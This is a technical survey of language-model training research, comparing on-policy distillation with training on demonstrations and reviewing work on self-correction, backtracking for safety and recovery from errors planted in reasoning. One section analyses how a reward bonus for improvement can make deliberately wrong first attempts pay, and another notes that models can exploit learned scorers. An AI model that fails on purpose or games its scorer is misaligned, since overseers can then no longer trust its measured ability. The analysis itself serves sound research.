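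TCOD reported a baseline score of 28.8%, but the baseline scored 65.7% in the first re-run, before any tuning. The re-run trained the student on every action in a demonstration, whereas the original software trained only on the last one by default. A large part of the published gap may therefore have been unrelated to whose states the student trained on.

On-policy distillation still led in all four cases, so the re-runs don't show that it has no advantage. In three of those cases, the researchers chose settings using the same benchmarks they reported results on, which can inflate scores.

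### A controlled comparison of four methods

The main study by Xie and colleagues is a more careful test. They used reinforcement learning to turn copies of a starting model into specialist teachers, then trained another copy to imitate all of them. One set of teachers specialised in maths, database queries and following instructions, and the other in household tasks, online shopping and database queries.

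They did this with four models of 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters and tested the results on eleven benchmarks. For each combination of method, model and set of teachers, they tried up to five learning rates, chose among checkpoints on separate validation problems and trained three times with different random seeds. They measured success by the share of the teachers' gains that the student recovered:

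recovery = 100 × (student's total gain over the starting model) / (teachers' total gain)

The totals cover the benchmarks in the teachers' own fields, using the best teacher for each. The table averages results over the four models and two sets of teachers.

| Method | History the student reads | Author of the current turn | Recovery | Change on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, log loss | Teacher's | Teacher | 97.0% | −3.6 points |
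| Demonstrations, teacher's full probabilities | Teacher's | Teacher | 97.0% | −4.0 points |
| Prefix replay | Teacher's | Student | 96.6% | −3.3 points |
| On-policy distillation | Student's | Student | 97.4% | −2.5 points |

The differences in recovery are too small and inconsistent to show that any method is better. On-policy distillation preserved other skills slightly better on average, though not for every model.

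The result depended on tuning and filtering. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the learning rate changed the validation score of training on demonstrations by up to 11.3 points. The best learning rates for the two methods that train on teacher-written text were about five times those for the other two, so using the same rate for all four would have put one side at a disadvantage. Filtering out failed demonstrations raised recovery by 6.5 and 7.0 points with the two sets of teachers, but by at most 1.6 points for the methods that train on student-written text.

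### The cost of on-policy training

On-policy distillation is cheap beside reinforcement learning, but not beside training on demonstrations. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Xie and colleagues reported these costs in GPU-hours:

| Teachers | Training on demonstrations | On-policy distillation | Ratio | Generating the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, instructions, database | 25.9 | 383.3 | 14.8 | 13.6 |
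| Household, shopping, database | 18.0 | 415.8 | 23.1 | 45.3 |

The ratios leave out the last column. Including it lowers them to about 9.7 and 6.6 for a single training run that needs its own demonstrations. If a developer reuses the demonstrations for five runs, for example to tune the learning rate, the ratios are about 13 and 15. Demonstrations can be reused because they don't depend on the student, whereas every on-policy run has to generate new text.

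Generating the student's runs took 86% to 96% of the time in the two methods that used them, and scoring by the teacher took less than 3%, so a faster teacher would save little time. Prefix replay does not interact with the environment, but it still took 355.8 GPU-hours in the second setting because the student has to write a new turn for each training example.

### Why demonstrations can be enough

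Xie and colleagues explain their result with a bound on whole runs. Let L_demo be the KL divergence from the teacher to the student, summed over all the tokens in a run and averaged over the teacher's runs. Let L_own be the divergence in the other direction, summed in the same way over the student's runs. Then

difference in success rate ≤ √(smaller of L_demo and L_own / 2)

If L_demo is 0.02, the student's success rate when it acts alone is within 10 percentage points of the teacher's. A low enough loss on demonstrations limits the damage from exposure bias, even though the student never trained on its own text. Task length doesn't appear separately because L_demo is summed over tokens and so already accounts for it.

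This bound is too weak to explain results on long tasks, because it gives no information once the smaller of the two summed divergences reaches 2. In Li and colleagues' software experiments, the student models differed from their teacher by about 0.1 per token on their own runs. If the divergence on the teacher's runs was similar, both sums would reach 2 after about 20 tokens, but a software run contains many thousands.

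The analysis also compares the two directions of KL divergence at the same prefix. If the teacher's and student's probabilities for each token differ by at most a factor of e^m, so do the two divergences. For m = 0.1, the divergences differ by at most about 11%. The choice between forward and reverse KL therefore matters little when the student is close to the teacher.

The shared starting model helps in this respect. It also guarantees that the student can represent each teacher exactly, because the student could adopt that teacher's weights. Matching all three teachers at once is harder, but even a method without training came close. The researchers took the change in weights that had produced each teacher, scaled it and added all three changes to the starting model, which recovered an average of 96.6% of the gains with the first set of teachers and 87.9% with the second. Imitating such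 closely related teachers is an unusually easy test.

Filtering helps by changing what the student imitates. A student that perfectly matched only the teacher's successful runs would always succeed on those problems, even where the teacher sometimes failed. But filtering requires a reliable checker and a teacher that succeeds often enough. In the software trial by Li and colleagues, only 29% of the teacher's runs passed the tests.

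### How the trials fit the theory

None of the trials meets every condition of the theorem in which length doesn't matter, since its fastest version assumes an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation. The study with shared starting models comes closest. Its students could represent each teacher, the filtered demonstrations had few errors that mattered, and the researchers tuned the training well. On-policy training didn't win in that study, and the theory gives no general reason to expect it to under such conditions.

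The software trials are further from these conditions. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model probably can't reproduce Claude 3.7 Sonnet exactly, and a 4-billion-parameter model probably can't reproduce a 30-billion-parameter teacher exactly. Training on the learner's own states may help in such cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In three of the four re-run comparisons, the teacher was also larger than the student, and the advantage shrank to between 0.1 and 2.8 points.

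Xie and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter students with 8-billion-parameter teachers. Students trained on demonstrations recovered 92.5% and 99.3% of the gains with the two sets of teachers, while those trained by on-policy distillation recovered 77.4% and 73.3%. But training on demonstrations also lowered scores on other benchmarks by 9.2 and 14.8 points, compared with 2.3 and 3.3 for on-policy distillation. So a student that can't represent its teacher may learn the target tasks better from demonstrations but forget more of what it could do before.

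The gains on software might come from longer tasks, the shortage of successful demonstrations, less thorough tuning of the baseline or a real benefit from training on the student's mistakes. To separate these, researchers would need to repeat the software trials with a separately tuned learning rate and several training runs for each method, and with enough attempts by the teacher to supply equal numbers of successful demonstrations. They would also need two teachers, one trained from the student's own starting model and one much larger. To test whether on-policy training had improved recovery, they could give the trained students identical histories that contain a wrong edit and count how often each student repairs it.

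## Training models to notice and repair their own errors

To repair a mistake, a model has to detect that something is wrong, find the wrong step and write a correct one. It also has to leave its work alone when nothing is wrong, and this becomes more important as models get better. Suppose a model answers a share a of problems correctly and then reviews every answer. If the review fixes a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones, accuracy changes by

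(1 − a) × f − a × b

When a is 50%, the review helps as long as f is larger than b. When a is 95%, f has to be more than 19 times as large as b.

### Asking a model to check its answer

The first attempts at self-correction relied on prompts alone. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, criticise the answer and answer again, without telling them whether the first answer was right. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5% after two rounds.

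Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction because a grader who had the correct answers stopped the process once the model answered correctly. The model therefore could not replace a right answer with a wrong one, so even a random new guess could raise the score but not lower it. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with such a grader but fell to 38.1% after a single round without one.

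Self-correction should also be compared with other uses of the same computation. When Huang and colleagues had several copies of a model debate maths problems, accuracy was 83.0% with nine responses per problem. A majority vote among nine independent answers was 88.2% accurate.

These models were built before training for long reasoning became common. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested newer ones on BIG-Bench Mistake, a benchmark in which models must find the first wrong step in a solution.

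| Model | Arithmetic | Tracking shuffled objects | Sorting words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44% | 62% | 35% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 76% | 83% | 3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 76% | 84% | 51% |
| o3 | 91% | 92% | 64% |

The two Qwen3 models are the same size, but only the second reasons at length before answering. The extra reasoning made almost no difference on two of the tasks and a very large difference on the third.

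### Detecting an error without repairing it

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied error detection and repair separately in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained language models from scratch on artificial word problems in which some quantities depend on others. The arithmetic is easy, so the main difficulty is computing the quantities in a workable order. A model typically goes wrong by starting on a quantity before computing everything that quantity depends on.

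A simple classifier used a model's internal activations to predict, with 99% accuracy, whether a quantity was ready to compute. But it detected only about 60% of the model's own mistakes. The researchers used the classifier to delete suspect steps and have the model try again, up to ten times per solution. This raised accuracy only from 78% to 80% on problems with 23 operations, when training had included at most 15, though a perfect detector would have helped much more.

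The preceding part of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that some mistakes are visible in a model's activations before it writes the first step of the solution, so trying again may well repeat them.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between detection and repair in ordinary language models. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt, the researchers' classifier scored the correct one higher 95% of the time, and 79% of the time after only the first step. The models' stated confidence hardly differed, at 4.87 out of 5 for correct attempts and 4.55 for incorrect ones. But the researchers could not use the internal signal to fix the errors. A classifier that works after one step may partly measure how hard a problem is, which would give the model no information about what to change.

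### Training data with mistakes and retries

Ye and colleagues then added mistakes and corrections to the training data. At the start of each step, with probability p, software inserted a mistake, which was a quantity the model could not compute yet, followed by a special token meaning "go back". It could insert several mistakes in a row, so with p = 0.5 each step had one on average. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so models whose data contained more mistakes trained on fewer problems.

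| Chance of a planted mistake (p) | Accuracy on problems with 23 operations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.9% |
| 0.1 | 90.6% |
| 0.2 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% |

Training on so many mistakes need not teach a model to make them. With p = 0.2, a step still starts correctly 80% of the time, and the mistakes are spread over many different quantities. Even if p is 0.5 and a step has two correct openings and eight wrong ones, each correct opening has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that favours its most probable tokens still starts correctly. With p = 0.2, the trained models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Leaving the planted mistakes out of the loss, so that the model trained only on the text around them, was mostly unnecessary.

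Real solutions don't come with labelled mistakes, so the researchers also tried a substitute that is easier to produce: they inserted a quantity from later in the correct solution too early, then cancelled it. With p = 0.2 this was nearly as good as using real mistakes (91.0%), but with p = 0.5 accuracy fell to 61.1%. Some of these "mistakes" were valid next steps, so a model that sees too many of them learns to cancel correct work.

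Adding the same data after pretraining worked less well. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a model trained only on correct solutions, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. With p = 0.2, accuracy was between 63% and 79% depending on the settings, compared with 77.7% before fine-tuning. Training all the weights raised it to 88.3%, but required as much computation as pretraining. They suggest that a model has to reorganise its internal computation to find an alternative after a mistake, and that a small addition to the weights can't do this.

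### Errors by the user and errors by the model

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, got much more from LoRA, probably because the model had already learned to correct errors in other people's text. Tsui put the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The *blind spot* is the share of correction ability that disappears in the second case:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

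A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. If it reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% after its own, the blind spot is 75%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. One model explained why 1 + 1 is not 3 when a user made that claim, but when the same sentence was in its own reply, it ended the reply there.

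Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% with thinking on. "Wait" prevents a model from stopping right after its mistake, which may account for part of the gain. All the answers in these tests were wrong, so the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

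Tsui attributes the blind spot to the data used to turn text predictors into assistants. In several common datasets, the median example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However", while in two datasets written by reasoning models the medians were 30 and 170 per example. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections cut its blind spot by 76%. The model improved on maths even though nearly all the examples were about other subjects, so it probably learned when to correct itself rather than how to do the maths. The models that Ye and colleagues trained had never seen a correction during pretraining, so fine-tuning had no existing skill to build on.

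Planted errors exaggerate how much this blind spot matters in practice. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to find the rest, whoever seemed to have made them. In Nam and colleagues' spatial problems, it hardly mattered who seemed to have made the error, so the size of the blind spot evidently depends on the task.

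### Answers that begin badly and turn back

Developers have used similar training data for safety. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that training a model to refuse harmful requests often mainly affects the first few tokens of its answers. If an answer begins by complying, little then stops the model from continuing. As a defence, the paper proposes training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal.

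In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), the model writes a reset token after a partial unsafe answer and starts again. The unsafe text stays in the prefix, where it can help the model write a safer answer, but the software hides it from the user. Answers written after a reset were almost always safe. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), this kind of training typically leaves the unsafe text out of the loss, so the model learns to reset and refuse without learning to write that text.

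Harmful answers are easier to repair than maths errors because a refusal is a safe continuation of almost any harmful answer. The model has to detect the problem but not work out a new solution. Discarding the whole answer and starting again is wasteful when only one sentence in several pages is unacceptable, so *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) trains models to go back to a chosen point and replace only the offending part.

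Changing the order of training examples can also strengthen the effect of safety training on later parts of an answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), this suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, and made the models more resistant to attacks that write the beginning of the answer for them.

### Rewarding a whole text

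Ranzato and colleagues avoided the label problem of scheduled sampling by scoring the finished text instead of each token. Their method, MIXER, starts with a model trained by teacher forcing. The model then writes the last two or three words of each training sequence itself and receives a single score for how well the result matches the reference. Training makes the chosen words more likely if the score is higher than expected and less likely if it is lower. The model gradually writes more of each sequence until it writes all of it.

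MIXER raised the score for German-to-English translation from 17.7 to 20.7, slightly above scheduled sampling's 20.1. On headline writing, it raised the score from 13.0 to 16.2, while scheduled sampling lowered it to 12.2. Starting this kind of reinforcement learning from an untrained model never worked, because a model that picks randomly among thousands of words almost never produces anything worth rewarding.

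The results also depended on the score used in training. Headline models trained to maximise ROUGE, which measures overlap with the reference text, scored lower on BLEU, another overlap measure, than models trained by teacher forcing (5.8 against 8.2). MIXER trains a model on its own prefixes, but it rewards resemblance to the reference text, and reference headlines contain no corrections.

### Why recorded corrections are not enough

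Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to improve their own answers. The model solves a problem, receives a message that there might be an error, and writes a second solution. The message is the same whether or not the first solution was correct.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* first tested ordinary training on recorded corrections, using Gemini 1.5 Flash. One dataset contained cases in which the model had successfully corrected itself, and another paired its wrong solutions with correct ones. The table compares the results of training on each dataset with those of SCoRe, the paper's reinforcement learning method, on 500 competition-style maths problems. The last two columns give shares of all problems.

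| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Wrong solutions paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right solutions | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

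Training on successful corrections taught the model to change answers without teaching it when to. All the examples began with a wrong solution, so the model never saw a case in which it should change nothing. Adding such cases to the paired data made the model stop correcting anything, which Kumar and colleagues call *behaviour collapse*.

The other obstacle was distribution shift. With more training on the paired data, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of recorded first attempts but worse at correcting its own new attempts. The same thing happened in programming. A Gemini 1.0 Pro model trained on paired data repaired 59.8% of faulty programs written by another model, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. But when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points, while SCoRe's rose by 12.2.

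### The two stages of SCoRe

Training a model on its own first attempts removes the distribution shift, but it doesn't prevent collapse. The model can earn full reward on the training problems either by correcting a bad first solution or by writing a good one and repeating it. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning, the first and second attempts both improved, but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model soon almost never changed its answers.

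SCoRe makes repeating the first answer less attractive in two stages:

1. The model receives a reward only for the second attempt. A strong KL penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model, so it can't raise the reward by getting everything right at once.
2. The model receives a reward for both attempts, plus a bonus for improvement.

Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Apart from the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model, the total reward in the second stage is

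r₁ + r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁)

where α sets the size of the bonus. The last term is negative when the model spoils a correct answer.

On the maths problems, the original model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points between attempts, while that of the model trained with SCoRe rose by 4.4. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer correct answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. The model trained with SCoRe had fewer wrong answers to fix, but the share it fixed was still only about one in seven, up from about one in ten. In programming, most of the improvement came from fixing more wrong answers. The share of problems that went from wrong to right rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, and the share that went from right to wrong fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

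Leaving out the first stage reduced the gain between maths attempts from 4.4 points to 2.2, and leaving out the bonus reduced it to 2.6. One point is only five problems, so these comparisons are less certain than the overall result. With 32 solutions allowed per problem, using half of them for revisions raised accuracy by 10.5 points, compared with 7.4 for a majority vote among independent solutions.

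### Rewarding deliberate mistakes

A bonus for improvement can give a model an incentive to get its first attempt wrong on purpose. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value of α above 1, and the table shows how this affects the total reward.

| First attempt, second attempt | No bonus | α = 0.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, right | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
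| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When α is above 1, a model that can solve a problem gets more reward by writing a wrong solution and then correcting it than by solving it correctly from the start. The KL penalty discourages this, since the original model didn't make mistakes on purpose, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

There is little sign that it happened in these experiments. On the maths problems, first attempts were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus. In programming, first-attempt accuracy was 53.7% before SCoRe and 52.4% after, too small a drop to mean much. Longer training or a larger bonus could have a different effect, so developers who use such a reward should track first-attempt accuracy as well as the size of the improvement.

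### Reinforcement learning on final answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simpler method that rewards correct final answers and the required format, with no separate reward for corrections. DeepSeek applied it to a pretrained model without first training on examples of reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly at one point in training.

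For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and each answer receives a score based on how its reward compares with the others:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same score. If all 16 are wrong, each scores zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

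When the reward depends only on the final answer, it is hard to tell which tokens deserve the credit. This is called the *credit assignment problem*. If an answer contains "2 oranges × $3 = $5. Wait, 2 × 3 is 6" and ends with the correct total, training makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. If an answer is wrong, training makes every token in it less likely, including any sound steps before the mistake.

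Over many answers, these effects partly cancel. Suppose the model reaches the right total 90% of the time when it makes no slip, 80% of the time when it slips and writes "Wait", and never when it slips and writes "Total". Training then favours "Wait" over "Total" after a slip. If the model writes each word half the time after a slip, answers with a slip succeed only 40% of the time, so training also discourages the slip.

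As the model gets better at repairing mistakes, a reward for the final answer does less to discourage them. If answers with and without mistakes succeeded equally often, the reward would no longer favour avoiding them. Unlike a large bonus for improvement, it never gives a deliberate mistake more reward than a correct start. But it doesn't penalise the extra text a repair requires unless the answer runs into a length limit.

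Scoring each step separately would make it easier to tell which steps helped or hurt the result. But DeepSeek decided against using a neural network to score the reasoning, because models can learn to exploit the scorer's weaknesses during long training.

The self-checking in DeepSeek's model appeared while its accuracy was rising, but final accuracy doesn't show how much of the improvement came from repairing mistakes. Researchers can test repair directly by planting an error in a model's reasoning and checking whether the model corrects it.

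### Recovery from errors planted in reasoning

Von Recum and colleagues interrupted nine open reasoning models at five points in correct solutions to 600 maths problems. Some interruptions added a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, and others added random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued its own reasoning eight times, and the researchers counted a recovery if at least five of the eight attempts reached the right answer.

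Most models recovered almost every time, though less often from early interruptions. The strongest recovered more than 99% of the time, even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning. Every model had already solved all the problems without interruption, so these rates apply to errors that a model can recognise and to problems within its ability.

When one model continued another's interrupted reasoning on logic problems, recovery depended mainly on which model was continuing. QwQ-32B recovered 97% of the time when it took over from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The smaller model recovered 67% of the time when it took over from QwQ-32B, about the same as when it continued its own reasoning (65%).

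Recovery also takes extra text. A wrong step made QwQ-32B's reasoning about 16% longer, while an irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph made it 167% longer. For the smallest model, the increases were 32% and 665%.

Models recover far less often when the planted text is a complete wrong solution. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) put such solutions into the reasoning of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and accuracy dropped sharply. Accuracy also dropped when the planted text solved an unrelated question, even though the models were good at identifying such text as irrelevant when asked. When only the first tenth of the irrelevant text was present, larger models were more likely than smaller ones to continue it.

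Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a complete wrong solution helped considerably, but the models still did much worse than when they started from scratch. After an irrelevant passage, the phrase helped only a little. In tests by von Recum and colleagues, adding "Wait" after a wrong step raised the recovery rate by less than one percentage point on average, because the models usually recovered without it. The largest gain, about 20 percentage points, came after an early switch to an unrelated topic.

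Expressions of doubt became more common just after an interruption and returned to their usual level within about five sentences. They were only slightly more common in attempts that ended correctly, so they are a weak predictor of whether a particular attempt will succeed. Still, removing doubt seemed to reduce accuracy. When another model rewrote the reasoning so far in more confident language, the original model continued in that style, often wrote much less and was more likely to get the answer wrong. However, the rewriting model was not a reasoning model, and it may have changed other features of the text that affect accuracy.
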